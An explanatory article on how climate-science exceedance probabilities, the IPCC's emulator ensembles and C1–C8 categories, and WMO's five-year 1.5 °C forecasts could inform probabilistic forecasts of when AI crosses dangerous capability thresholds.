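# Forecasting when AI will cross dangerous capability thresholds: what can be borrowed from climate exceedance probabilities

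## What is an exceedance probability, and how does it differ from a predicted date?

An exceedance probability is the chance that a quantity passes a stated level within a stated period. Engineers use it to plan for floods and heavy rain. Climate scientists use it to describe how likely global warming is to exceed 1.5 °C or 2 °C by a certain year, or on a certain path of greenhouse gas emissions. They give a probability because a single predicted date would hide how unsure they are.

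Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) more often come as dates. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord quotes this prediction and argues that people should spread their expectations over a much wider range of years. Timing matters because safeguards take time to build, and companies and governments want them ready before any AI system can do something as dangerous as guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

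AI forecasters could report their forecasts of dangerous capabilities the way climate scientists report theirs of warming. Surveys have asked AI researchers for probabilities by year since 2016, but adopting the full approach is still a proposal. The comparison also fails in places, mainly because no stable model links inputs such as computing power to dangerous capabilities the way climate models link emissions to warming.

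### From a level to a crossing date

Hydrologists define an exceedance probability over a fixed period, usually a year. If X is the largest river flow in a year and F(x) is the chance that X stays at or below x, the exceedance probability is P(X > x) = 1 − F(x), the definition in *Comparing Simultaneous and Pointwise Confidence Intervals for Hydrological Processes*. The probability grows with the length of the period, so a percentage means little unless the period is stated. In the South African city of Nelspruit, a day with at least 100 mm of rain has a 0.10 chance of occurring in one year and a 0.41 chance of occurring at least once in five, according to *Statistical analysis of annual maximum daily rainfall for Nelspruit and its environs*. The five-year figure is 1 − 0.9⁵, which assumes that years are independent. *Flood exposure and poverty in 188 countries* notes that a flood with a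 1% chance each year has about a 10% chance of occurring in a decade and a 50% chance over a 68-year lifetime.

For AI it is more natural to hold the level fixed and vary the period. Call the first date on which the threshold is passed the crossing date, T. Nobody knows T in advance, so a forecaster treats it as uncertain and gives P(T ≤ t), the chance that the crossing comes by date t. This is the same exceedance probability seen from the side of time. The threshold has been passed by t exactly when the highest value reached up to t lies above it:

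P(T ≤ t) = P(highest value up to t > threshold)

The words "up to t" matter for warming because it can pass 1.5 °C and later fall back below it. The chance of *ever* passing a level by 2100 is therefore larger than the chance of being above it *in* 2100. The two chances are the same for the best ability any AI system has shown so far, since that maximum can only rise or stay the same.

P(T ≤ t), the probability that AI crosses the threshold by date t, rises or stays level as t increases. The chance of a crossing between two dates is the difference between their probabilities. Unlike a predicted date, this curve can also include the possibility that AI never crosses the threshold. If it levels off at 85%, there is a 15% chance of no crossing, perhaps because development stops or the ability proves out of reach.

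A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer's safety policy or a regulator requires stronger safeguards. Unlike 1.5 °C, it is usually imprecise, and companies word their thresholds quite differently. Ord compares such concepts to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers on the ground can sensibly plan for being inside it, but once the haze thickens around them they may disagree about whether they have entered. Similarly, two people can agree on every fact about an AI system and still disagree about T, so a forecast needs a resolution rule that states in advance what evidence will settle whether the threshold has been crossed.

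### What "we expect it in 2029" might mean

A point forecast is a single predicted value or date, and there are several ways to derive one from a curve. The median is the date by which the chance of a crossing reaches 50%. The mode is the most likely year, when the curve climbs most steeply. The mean is the average of all possible dates, weighted by their probabilities. "We expect it in 2029" could refer to any of these.

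The most likely year, the median and the mean of a forecast can be far apart. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has published his distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. According to Forethought, his most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that it happens by then, so he thinks it will probably happen later. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. The long tail of late dates would also make his mean later than 2028. If a forecaster gives any chance that the event never happens, the mean is infinite and therefore useless, but the median is still a finite date as long as that chance is below one half.

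A predicted date can also come from a single run of a computer model. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sometimes runs its model once with every parameter set to its median, and the resulting date can differ significantly from the median of many runs with varied parameters (*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*). When the group's records gave only "2030", it had to assume the middle of that year. Some confusion over its scenario *AI 2027* came from reporters who compared an old mode with newer medians. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, acknowledged in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that one could debate whether "most likely" meant the mode or the median.

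Gneiting argues in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that a forecaster needs to be told in advance either which summary to report, such as the mean or a quantile, or how the error will be scored. The two instructions are nearly equivalent. Lecture slides from CUSO, a Swiss doctoral programme, give the standard results that the mean minimises expected squared error and the median minimises expected absolute error. Two honest forecasters with identical beliefs can therefore name different years because they are minimising different errors.

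Sometimes a speaker gives more than one date. A month after his first statement, Amodei said a comparable level of AI would arrive "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and "almost certainly no later than 2030". These are rough exceedance probabilities in words, and they would be two points on a curve if numbers replaced "possibly" and "almost certainly".

### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

Climate scientists distinguish forecasts from projections, which AI forecasters often conflate. A climate forecast estimates what the climate will actually do, starting from its present state. A climate projection simulates how the climate would respond to a scenario, an assumed path of future emissions. *Reference sheet of climate adaptation terms*, from California's utilities regulator (CPUC), gives both definitions, which come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations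 body that assesses climate research. Scenarios are internally consistent assumptions, useful for working out what would follow from them. The glossary in the IPCC's *Annex I* describes them as "neither predictions nor forecasts".

In an AI forecast, the scenario might be a path of computing power. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of a crossing by 2030 if computing power keeps growing at its present rate, and 10% if growth stalls. Both figures are conditional, so to get the overall chance of a crossing, the forecaster must also put a probability on each scenario. With 70% on continued growth and 30% on a stall, the overall chance is 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.31. Another forecaster could accept both conditional figures and still reach a different total because the two disagree only about investment or chip supply.

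Forecasts that look unconditional can also depend on conditions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that, by 2047, unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. But respondents had to assume that science continues without major negative disruption, a condition that people who quote "2047" tend to leave out.

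### Same median, opposite decisions

Someone who has to act may need the rest of the curve as well as the median, because two forecasts with the same median can differ in how widely they spread around it. In an invented example, two forecasters both put their median at the end of 2029. One is confident that the crossing will come close to that date, while the other thinks it could come soon, late or never.

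| Chance of a crossing | Confident forecaster | Unsure forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| by the end of 2027 | 5% | 25% |
| by the end of 2029 | 50% | 50% |
| by the end of 2035 | 95% | 70% |
| never | 1% | 15% |

Suppose a company must decide today whether to build a safeguard that would protect it until the end of 2027. The safeguard costs 15, and the company loses 100 if the crossing comes in that period and it has no safeguard. Without the safeguard, the expected loss is 100 times the probability of a crossing, so building is worthwhile when that probability exceeds 15%. The company should therefore build on the unsure forecaster's 25%, which gives an expected loss of 25, but not on the confident forecaster's 5%, which gives an expected loss of 5. A manager who had heard only "2029" from each forecaster could not tell the two cases apart.

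Meteorologists use the cost-loss rule to judge what a forecast is worth. Under this rule, a user takes protective action when the probability of bad weather exceeds C/L, the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. In the version that the Australian research centre CAWCR sets out, the user pays C whenever they protect, whether or not the bad weather arrives, and loses L whenever it arrives and they are unprotected. Following the rule keeps the average cost over many forecasts as low as possible.

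The rule's assumptions fit a frost warning better than an AI threshold. The safeguard has to work completely, and a crossing without it has to cause the full loss. If the safeguard would prevent only half the loss, the probability needed to justify building it rises to 15/(0.5 × 100) = 0.30, and the unsure forecaster's 25% is no longer enough. The decision maker must know the safeguard's cost and the size of the loss, in the same units, and must trust the probability. Building the safeguard must not change the chance of a crossing. The rule also treats the choice as now or never, although the decision maker may be able to wait a few months for a better forecast.

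Two further assumptions are harder to fix. The first is that the decision recurs often enough for luck to even out. This holds for a fruit grower who protects against frost on many nights, but a given AI threshold is crossed only once. The company can still minimise its expected cost, but it has no repeated events over which its actual costs would average out to that figure. The second assumption is indifference to risk, so that a certain cost of 15 is exactly as bad as a 15% chance of losing 100. Few people would feel that way about a loss that could ruin the company or kill many people. Aversion to such risks justifies acting at a probability below 0.15, though how far below is a matter of judgement.

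### How people read dates and probabilities

A date is easier to remember than a probability curve, and easier to build a budget or a hiring plan around. Probabilities are also easy to misread. People misuse predicted dates, but replacing the dates with curves would be worse if people ignored the curves.

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018), in which 408 people decided when to leave for a bus, with bonus pay that depended on their choices. Some saw only a most likely arrival time, while others saw various displays of the uncertainty. The best display was a plot of 50 dots, each standing for an equally likely arrival time. People who used it made choices worth 97% of the best possible payoff, about 5 percentage points more than people who saw only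 the single time. A cumulative curve, which is closely related to P(T ≤ t), did nearly as well.

A single probability stated in words was less dependable. Statements at the 60% and 99% levels helped, but those at the 85% level left people little better off than having no uncertainty information. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that readers may take both 85% and 99% to mean "high chance". *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023), a later analysis of the same experiment, points out that even a perfectly rational reader cannot tell apart two distributions that share the same one-line text, and so does worse on average. The two forecasters who share a median are an example of this problem.

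The bus riders had 40 attempts with feedback after each, and they improved with practice. A minister reading an AI forecast gets no such practice or feedback, so the benefit may not be the same size.

Wording that hints at a schedule causes a different error. In the experiments of *Expressing Flood Likelihood* (2017), people who read about floods as a return period, such as "100-year flood", judged a flood more likely when none had happened recently, as though it were due. People given a percent chance were the least influenced by recent floods. A median year may mislead readers in the same way as it approaches. If 2027 ends with no crossing and no other news, a crossing by the end of 2029 becomes less likely. The confident forecaster's probability falls from 50% to 47% (45 of the remaining 95 points), and the unsure forecaster's falls to 33% (25 of 75). Ord objects that most people treat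 a named year as the moment when they may start complaining that the event has not happened.

Researchers have not settled whether predicted dates alarm people more than exceedance probabilities do. *When, not if* (Ballard and Lewandowsky, 2015) found that a climate threat seemed more serious when the outcome was certain but its date was not than when the date was fixed but the outcome was uncertain. *Does 'When' really feel more certain than 'If'?* (Sleeth-Keppler, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2019) twice failed to reproduce the effect, once with climate projections and once with disease projections, and advised treating the two formats as equivalent. Both of the original researchers worked on the second paper, which makes its conclusion more persuasive. Neither paper tested a percentage for a stated year. *Is that the time?* (King's College London, 2026) found that environmental threats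 feel more urgent when the wording gives the time left instead of a calendar date, so the effect of a predicted date also depends on how it is expressed.

The format of the question also affects forecasters' answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an early survey of AI researchers, describes two ways to ask for points on the same probability curve: fix the years and ask for probabilities, or fix the probabilities and ask for years. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues gave each format to half the respondents. Those asked for probabilities put the 50% date for machines outperforming humans at every task 34 years away, while those asked for years put it 17 years away. A 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), found the same pattern, with timelines 57% shorter when respondents had to name years. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, and Grace and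 colleagues weighted them equally. If the pattern holds for dangerous capabilities, asking experts for exceedance probabilities by fixed years would make the danger look further off than asking them for dates, even with the same evidence.

A forecast can give readers both a probability curve and a date. In earlier research, bus riders wanted to see both the uncertainty and a single arrival time. Fernandes and colleagues therefore built each display in two versions, with and without the most likely time, and people in their pilot tests made about equally good decisions with either.

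## How do climate scientists turn an emissions scenario into a chance of exceeding 1.5 °C or 2 °C?

Climate scientists run one emissions scenario through a simple climate model hundreds or thousands of times, with slightly different physics in each run. The exceedance probability is the share of runs in which warming passes a given level. If warming exceeds 2 °C before 2100 in 150 of 600 runs, the chance of exceeding 2 °C this century is 25%, assuming emissions follow the scenario.

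The IPCC used this method in its Sixth Assessment, in the 2022 Working Group III report on cutting emissions. Kikstra, Nicholls and colleagues (2022) described each step in *The IPCC Sixth Assessment Report WGIII climate assessment of mitigation pathways* and released the software, so other researchers can repeat the calculation.

### From emissions to a share of runs

Research teams that model the economy, energy and land use together submitted 3,131 scenarios, including regional ones. The IPCC discarded global scenarios whose figures for recent years were too far from reality, most often because they had the wrong amount of solar, wind or nuclear power in 2020. It also excluded those without enough emissions data to calculate temperatures up to 2100. That left 1,202 scenarios.

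The software first scales each scenario's emissions to match the historical record in 2015, then gradually phases out the correction. Without it, any disagreement between teams about how much the world emitted in 2015 would lead to a difference in projected warming. For carbon dioxide (CO2) from fossil fuels and industry, the correction ends in 2080. If a scenario starts 4% too low, the software raises it by about 4% in 2015 and about 2% in the late 2040s.

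Next, the software fills gaps in the scenario, because the calculation needs emissions paths for 52 gases and other pollutants, and few teams model them all. If a scenario has no figures for soot, for example, the software estimates them from other scenarios with similar fossil CO2 emissions. No method for this is uniquely correct. The IPCC accepted the estimates only for scenarios that already included fossil CO2, CO2 from land use, methane and nitrous oxide.

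An emulator then estimates the warming from the completed emissions. Emulators are simple, fast climate models that scientists tune to match observations and the results of complex models. Complex models simulate the atmosphere and ocean in far more detail, but running them on every scenario would have taken too long. The IPCC had three weeks, from 11 October to 1 November 2021, between the cut-off for new scenarios and the deadline for its final draft to governments.

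Working Group III mainly used two emulators, MAGICC and FaIR. MAGICC treats the atmosphere as four connected boxes, one over land and one over ocean in each hemisphere, above a 50-layer ocean. FaIR links a model of the carbon cycle to a two-layer ocean. Both calculate how much of each gas stays in the air, how much heat it traps and how fast the surface warms.

Nobody knows the exact values of the physical quantities inside an emulator. One is climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of CO2 in the air. Another is how much sulphate particles, which come from burning coal and oil, cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Scientists therefore run the emulator with many parameter sets, each a complete list of plausible values. The IPCC used 600 parameter sets for MAGICC and 2,237 for FaIR. Each set produces one temperature path, and the paths together form an ensemble.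 The exceedance probability is a count:

P(level passed by date t) = (runs whose highest warming up to t is above the level) ÷ (all runs)

Repeating the count for successive dates gives the probability of crossing by each date, P(T ≤ t). Using a finite number of runs adds little error. If 600 runs were independent random draws, a share of 25% would have a standard error of less than 2 percentage points. The choice of emulator can affect the estimate far more.

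### The categories C1 to C8

The IPCC sorted its scenarios into eight categories by these shares. A scenario goes into the lowest category whose rule it meets.

| Category | Rule for warming this century |
|---|---|
| C1 | at least a 33% chance of never passing 1.5 °C, and more than a 50% chance of being below it in 2100 |
| C2 | less than a 33% chance of never passing 1.5 °C, but more than a 50% chance of being below it in 2100 |
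| C3 | more than a 67% chance of staying below 2 °C |
| C4 | more than a 50% chance of staying below 2 °C |
| C5 | more than a 50% chance of staying below 2.5 °C |
| C6 | more than a 50% chance of staying below 3 °C |
| C7 | more than a 50% chance of staying below 4 °C |
| C8 | at least a 50% chance of reaching 4 °C |

The IPCC describes C1 as limiting warming to 1.5 °C "with no or limited overshoot", but a scenario can qualify even with a 67% chance of passing 1.5 °C at some point, as long as warming is more likely than not to be back below that level in 2100. C3 and C4 both use a 2 °C limit and differ only in how likely a scenario must be to stay below it.

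Sorting by a fixed share also makes small differences between emulators look large. MAGICC puts 97 scenarios in C1 and FaIR puts 203 there, even though the typical warming in 2050 across all 1,202 scenarios is 1.8 °C by MAGICC and 1.7 °C by FaIR. Many scenarios must lie so close to the C1 boundary that a tenth of a degree moves them across it. The IPCC used MAGICC for the official categories, and readers can't tell from the label "C1" alone how much it depends on that choice.

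### Why trust the runs?

The share of runs that exceed 1.5 °C or 2 °C is reliable only if the parameter sets are well chosen, because bad ones would produce equally precise percentages. FaIR's developers started with a million parameter sets and kept those that reproduced surface temperatures since 1850, the heat gained by the ocean since 1971 and the amount of CO2 in the air in 2014, and that also matched an accepted estimate of how much emitted CO2 stays in the air. About one in 450 met these criteria. MAGICC's developers searched for parameter sets that fit the evidence, then reweighted them to bring the results closer to the IPCC's own estimates.

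Those estimates came from Working Group I, which assesses the physical science. It found that MAGICC and FaIR typically matched its central estimates to within 5%, and matched the upper and lower ends of its ranges to within 10% in more than 80% of cases. In a separate comparison, emulators reproduced the surface temperatures of more complex models with a typical error of no more than 0.2 °C. But scientists had tuned the emulators to Working Group I's estimates, so the close match to those estimates is evidence that the tuning worked, not independent evidence that the estimates are right.

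Past warming alone would not narrow the parameter sets enough. Kikstra and colleagues cite estimates that, by the 2010s, methane had warmed the planet by 0.5 °C and sulphate particles had cooled it by the same amount. The temperature record can therefore fit either a climate that is very sensitive to greenhouse gases and strongly cooled by sulphates, or a less sensitive one with weaker cooling. These two climates would warm by different amounts once countries cut their sulphur pollution, so the developers also use evidence about ocean heat and the carbon cycle.

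Scientists can check an emulator's result with simple arithmetic, which is another reason to trust it. The check works because warming from CO2 is nearly proportional to the total amount that people have ever emitted, almost regardless of when they emitted it. As CO2 builds up, each extra tonne in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before, but land and ocean also absorb a smaller share of new emissions, so more of each tonne stays in the air and the two effects roughly cancel.

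### A worked example

The IPCC's best estimate is 0.45 °C of warming per 1,000 GtCO2 (billion tonnes of CO2), with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C. To get a probability, we can assume the true value follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0.45 °C and a standard deviation of 0.18 °C.

The example starts from 1.4 °C, the present level of long-term warming according to the insurance magazine Carrier Management (2026). That leaves 0.6 °C before 2 °C. If the world emits another 1,000 GtCO2, warming passes 2 °C only if the true warming per 1,000 GtCO2 is above 0.60 °C. This threshold is 0.83 standard deviations above the mean, so the chance of passing 2 °C is about 20%, assuming a normal distribution. If the world emits 1,500 GtCO2, the threshold falls to 0.40 °C per 1,000 GtCO2 (0.6 ÷ 1.5), and the chance rises to about 61%.

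| Further CO2 emissions | Years at the present rate | Warming per 1,000 GtCO2 needed to pass 2 °C | Chance of passing 2 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 Gt | 25 | 0.60 °C | 20% |
| 1,333 Gt | 33 | 0.45 °C | 50% |
| 1,500 Gt | 38 | 0.40 °C | 61% |
| 2,000 Gt | 50 | 0.30 °C | 80% |

Emitting 1,500 Gt instead of 1,000 Gt triples the chance of passing 2 °C. The years in the table assume emissions of 40 Gt a year, a rate taken from Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reprints the summary of the latest annual report from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). UNEP estimates that every five years at current levels adds around 200 GtCO2 and about 0.1 °C to peak warming. The formula gives 0.09 °C for the same 200 Gt.

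The example is too optimistic because it leaves out the sulphate particles and every gas except CO2. At 40 Gt a year, it reaches a 50% chance of passing 2 °C in the late 2050s. The "medium" scenario for the next IPCC assessment, which resembles today's policies, crosses 2 °C around 2050, according to Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*. Its CO2 emissions also follow a different path, so the omitted pollutants may not explain the whole gap.

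A policymaker can also run the same arithmetic backwards, choosing an acceptable chance of staying below a temperature limit and calculating how much CO2 the world may still emit, known as the carbon budget. In this example, a 50% chance of staying below 2 °C (the C4 standard) allows 1,333 Gt, while a 67% chance (the C3 standard) allows about 1,130 Gt. The difference is about 200 Gt, or five years of emissions at the present rate.

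The budget for 1.5 °C is nearly gone. The example gives 222 Gt for an even chance. Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares* reports that UNEP's own figure is only 130 Gt from the start of 2026, which is a little over three years of emissions. UNEP's figure is lower partly because warming from other gases uses up some of the budget, and UNEP may also have set a different chance of success.

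### Where judgement enters

The result is sensitive to the estimate of current warming. *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), by Climate Action Tracker, a group that evaluates national climate policies, puts warming at 1.3 °C in 2024. Starting the example from 1.3 °C instead of 1.4 °C cuts the chance of passing 2 °C after another 1,000 Gt from 20% to 8%. The IPCC dealt with this by setting average warming in 1995–2014 to 0.85 °C, its best estimate, in every emulator run and letting the runs differ from there. This keeps scenarios comparable but leaves uncertainty about past warming out of the percentages.

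A harder decision was how much weight to give each complex model. Several of the models available for the IPCC's Sixth Assessment had a climate sensitivity above 5 °C, while the IPCC judged from other evidence that the true value was very likely between 2 and 5 °C. Some of these models had also simulated more warming in recent decades than thermometers recorded. In earlier assessments, the IPCC had largely weighted the complex models equally. This time it combined their projections with observed warming and its own estimate of climate sensitivity, which gave less weight to the models that warm too fast. The developers tuned the emulators to the resulting estimates, so the decision also affects Working Group III's exceedance probabilities.

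In the worked example, suppose the IPCC had let the fast-warming models raise the mean from 0.45 °C per 1,000 GtCO2 to 0.55 °C, a figure invented for illustration, and had left the spread unchanged. The chance of passing 2 °C after another 1,000 Gt would have been 39% instead of 20%.

There is a strong case for down-weighting models that reproduce the recent past poorly, since their projections are less likely to be right. But a model that matches the past well can still be wrong about the future. Clouds, for example, may respond differently in a much warmer world, and a model that looks too hot today could turn out to be right about them. Down-weighting mostly reduces the probability of the hottest outcomes, so a mistake in the weights would matter most for the highest levels of warming. If every run leaves out some abrupt change, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, the ensemble assigns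 it no probability.

### Three sources of uncertainty

In 2009 the climate scientists Ed Hawkins and Rowan Sutton divided the uncertainty in temperature projections into three parts. Scenario uncertainty comes from not knowing future emissions, and model uncertainty comes from not knowing how strongly the climate responds to them. Natural variability is the climate's own fluctuation, such as the warm years of El Niño, when the tropical Pacific releases heat into the air.

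Hawkins and Sutton took projections from 15 complex models under three scenarios and fitted a smooth curve to each run. They used the wiggles around the curves to measure natural variability, the spread between models under the same scenario to measure model uncertainty, and the spread between the scenarios' averages to measure scenario uncertainty. For global temperature, natural variability mattered mainly in the first decade or so. Model uncertainty was the largest source of uncertainty for the next few decades, and scenario uncertainty had overtaken it by the end of the century.

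An emulator ensemble covers only model uncertainty. MAGICC and FaIR do not simulate natural variability, so their temperature paths are smooth. This works for estimating when warming crosses a threshold, because climate scientists define a crossing by a 20-year average rather than a single hot year. But leaving out variability would be a serious omission in an estimate of the chance that next year will be above 1.5 °C.

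The percentage does not include scenario uncertainty, because the IPCC usually assigns no probabilities to the scenarios. In MAGICC's projections, half of the 1,202 scenarios lead to 1.8 °C or less in 2100, but this does not mean that the world has an even chance of that outcome. Research teams write many scenarios to find out how countries could meet their climate goals, so a large share of the collection has deep emissions cuts. Similarly, the size of the scenario part of Hawkins and Sutton's result depends on which three scenarios they included.

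Climate researchers have argued over whether to assign probabilities to emissions scenarios. In 2001 the climatologist Stephen Schneider objected that readers who aren't given probabilities will invent their own, with less knowledge than the people who wrote the scenarios. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the IPCC's scenarios, replied that scientists can't estimate the probability of a social future the way they estimate a physical quantity. Emissions also depend on what governments decide after reading the report. A government comparing two policies needs the chance of exceeding 2 °C under each one, and an overall chance would blend them. A city planning a sea wall has little influence over global emissions, so it needs an overall chance. Without scenario probabilities, it has to weight the scenarios itself.

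### The IPCC's likelihood words

The IPCC often puts its probabilities into words, each with a fixed meaning.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| virtually certain | 99–100% |
| extremely likely | 95–100% |
| very likely | 90–100% |
| likely | 66–100% |
| more likely than not | above 50% |
| about as likely as not | 33–66% |
| unlikely | 0–33% |
| very unlikely | 0–10% |
| extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
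| exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

In the worked example, the chance of passing 2 °C is 20% ("unlikely") after another 1,000 Gt and 61% ("more likely than not") after 1,500 Gt. Most of the probability ranges for these terms overlap, so an outcome with a 97% chance can also correctly be called "likely". A "likely range" has at least a 66% chance of containing the true value. About 68% of a normal distribution lies within one standard deviation of the mean, so the example could treat half the width of the IPCC's likely range as one standard deviation.

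The likelihood terms can also reflect the IPCC's judgement about the models. In its Fifth Assessment, in 2013, the IPCC took the range containing the middle 90% of its complex models' results for future temperature and called it only "likely", because the models might share errors. That term allowed for up to a 34% chance of a result outside the range, compared with 10% based on the model results alone.

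The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that people who read sentences from IPCC reports took the probability terms to be less extreme than the IPCC intended. Readers gave "very likely" a probability well below 90%, for example. Printing the numbers beside the words reduced the misreading.

### Current figures

UNEP concluded in October 2026 that the world can no longer avoid exceeding 1.5 °C by more than 0.1 °C. In the lowest scenario it still considers feasible, there is a 66% chance of limiting peak warming to 1.7–1.8 °C and around a 50% chance of returning to 1.5 °C by 2100, according to Desdemona Despair. The Sixth Assessment's rules would place this scenario in C2 if the chance of returning to 1.5 °C is slightly above 50%, and in C3 if it is slightly below.

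UNEP's headline figures for other scenarios don't include a probability. *Global warming will breach 1.5°C* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that warming could reach 2.8 °C this century if current policies continue, or 2.6 °C if countries deliver their pledges. Joeri Rogelj, a climate scientist who contributed to UNEP's report, instead writes that current policies keep warming *below* 2.8 °C (Rogelj, 2026). In earlier editions, UNEP gave a 66% chance of staying below such figures, which leaves about a one-in-three chance of more warming. Climate Action Tracker's estimate for current policies is 2.7 °C, but readers can't tell whether it agrees with UNEP's without knowing the probability attached to each.

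Climate modellers have also written new scenarios for the next IPCC report, which is expected in 2028 or 2029, according to Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios*. The first temperature estimates for them come from FaIR. Carbon Brief reports that warming reaches 3.3 °C in 2100 in the highest scenario, compared with 4.6–4.9 °C in the highest scenarios of the previous three rounds. The new scenario has about half the cumulative CO2 emissions, so the drop does not mean that scientists now think the climate is less sensitive. Because the climate's response is uncertain, warming could still exceed 4 °C by 2100, according to the World Climate Research Programme's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer*. Even the medium scenario, which reaches 2.9 °C in 2100, has a one-in-four chance of exceeding 4 °C by 2150.

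## How far ahead do climate forecasts look, and how are they updated and checked?

Climate scientists forecast global temperature over periods from a few months to a century. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, gives probabilities for the next five years and replaces them every year. The IPCC looks ahead to 2100, and about seven years pass between its main assessments. WMO's forecasts are the closest climate equivalent to a regularly updated forecast of an AI threshold, because they specify a temperature level and a period, and the outcome is known within a few years.

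The latest forecast, in WMO's *New report suggests more global temperature records ahead* (2026), covers 2026 to 2030. It gives a 91% chance that at least one of those years will be more than 1.5 °C warmer than the average for 1850–1900, the usual stand-in for the preindustrial climate. The chance that the five-year average will be above 1.5 °C is 75%, and the chance that at least one year will be warmer than 2024, the warmest year on record, is 86%. The chance that any single year will be above 2 °C is less than 1%.

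### Starting from today's climate

The Met Office, the UK's weather service, combines forecasts from research institutes around the world, 13 of them in 2026. Four have a standing commitment: the Met Office itself, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, Germany's weather service and the Canadian Centre for Climate Modelling and Analysis. According to *WMO Global Annual to Decadal Climate Update* (Hermanson, Smith and colleagues, 2022), the others take part when their priorities and funding allow, so the mix of models changes from year to year. The institutes had exchanged forecasts informally since 2010. WMO published the first official update, *New climate predictions assess global temperatures in coming five years*, in 2020.

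The institutes use complex models like those behind projections to 2100, but they start each run from the observed state of the climate. The Met Office's *Decadal forecast 2018* (2019) started from observed ocean temperature and salinity, winds, and air temperature and pressure. These starting conditions help the models predict natural swings such as El Niño and its cool counterpart, La Niña. The emulator ensembles behind the IPCC's scenario categories leave out these swings.

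Small differences in starting conditions can grow large over time, so each institute runs its model several times, changing those conditions slightly. WMO's 2025 forecast, described in *Global climate predictions show temperatures expected to remain at or near record*, combined 220 runs.

Forecasters correct the runs in two ways before comparing them with 1.5 °C. First, they remove drift. Each model's own climate is a little too warm or too cold, and its runs drift towards that climate after they start. Forecasters measure the average drift in runs that begin from past conditions, then subtract it. Second, they convert the results, which are relative to a recent period such as 1981–2010, into warming since 1850–1900 by adding the observed temperature difference between the two periods. The probability is then the share of runs with at least one year above 1.5 °C, the same kind of count that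 the IPCC makes with its emulator runs.

The runs all assume the same path of emissions. Over five years the choice of path makes little difference, because greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time. The forecasts in WMO's *New climate predictions increase likelihood of temporarily reaching 1.5 °C* (2021) therefore left out the fall in emissions during the coronavirus lockdowns. A large volcanic eruption would matter more, because it could cool the planet for a while, and nobody can predict one years ahead.

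Starting from observations can change a forecast a great deal. Smith, Scaife and colleagues (2018), in *Predicted Chance That Global Warming Will Temporarily Exceed 1.5 °C*, published the first five-year forecast of this kind, which gave a 10% chance of at least one year above 1.5 °C in 2017–2021. Models that had not started from observations gave 50%, because they were already running warmer than the real climate. No year in that period passed 1.5 °C, which fits 10% better than 50%, though a single outcome can't prove that 10% was right.

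### Same threshold, different events

The 91% figure is the chance that at least one year is above 1.5 °C, and the 75% figure is the chance that the five-year average is. Suppose one run gives yearly temperatures of 1.42, 1.45, 1.60, 1.48 and 1.46 °C. One year is above 1.5 °C, but the average is only 1.48 °C. The average can't be above 1.5 °C unless at least one year is, so the 16-point difference between the two figures is the chance of getting at least one year above 1.5 °C while the average stays at or below it.

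The gap would be much wider if each year's temperature were independent of the others. A 38% chance of passing 1.5 °C in each year would then give a 91% chance of at least one such year (1 − 0.62⁵). But a typical year would fall short of 1.5 °C, so the five-year average would exceed it only about 25% of the time, assuming normally distributed temperatures. WMO's 75% is much higher because a model run that is warm in one year tends to be warm in the others too.

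The 86% figure is again about a single year, but the bar is higher, since 2024 reached about 1.55 °C.

A forecaster has to state how long the quantity must stay above the level, because otherwise "the chance of crossing it" could refer to several different probabilities. In its 2020 forecast, WMO gave a 70% chance of at least one month above 1.5 °C by the end of 2024, a 20% chance of at least one year, and a 3% chance that the five-year average would be above it.

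### Why the probability rose from 10% to 91%

The chance of at least one year above 1.5 °C has never fallen from one forecast to the next, though the first figure is in some doubt. WMO (2022) and WMO's *Global temperatures set to reach new records in next five years* (2023) gave it as 10%, but WMO's *Global temperature is likely to exceed 1.5°C above pre-industrial level temporarily* (2024) gave 20% for the same period without explaining the change. The next two figures come from the Met Office alone, which used ten runs of its own model for *Decadal forecast 2017* (2018) and again a year later.

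| Period | At least one year above 1.5 °C | Five-year average above 1.5 °C | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2021 | 10% | about 0% | Smith and colleagues |
| 2018–2022 | about 10% | not given | Met Office |
| 2019–2023 | about 10% | not given | Met Office |
| 2020–2024 | about 20% | about 3% | WMO |
| 2021–2025 | about 40% | 10% | WMO |
| 2022–2026 | 48% | 10% | WMO |
| 2023–2027 | 66% | 32% | WMO |
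| 2024–2028 | 80% | 47% | WMO |
| 2025–2029 | 86% | 70% | WMO |
| 2026–2030 | 91% | 75% | WMO |

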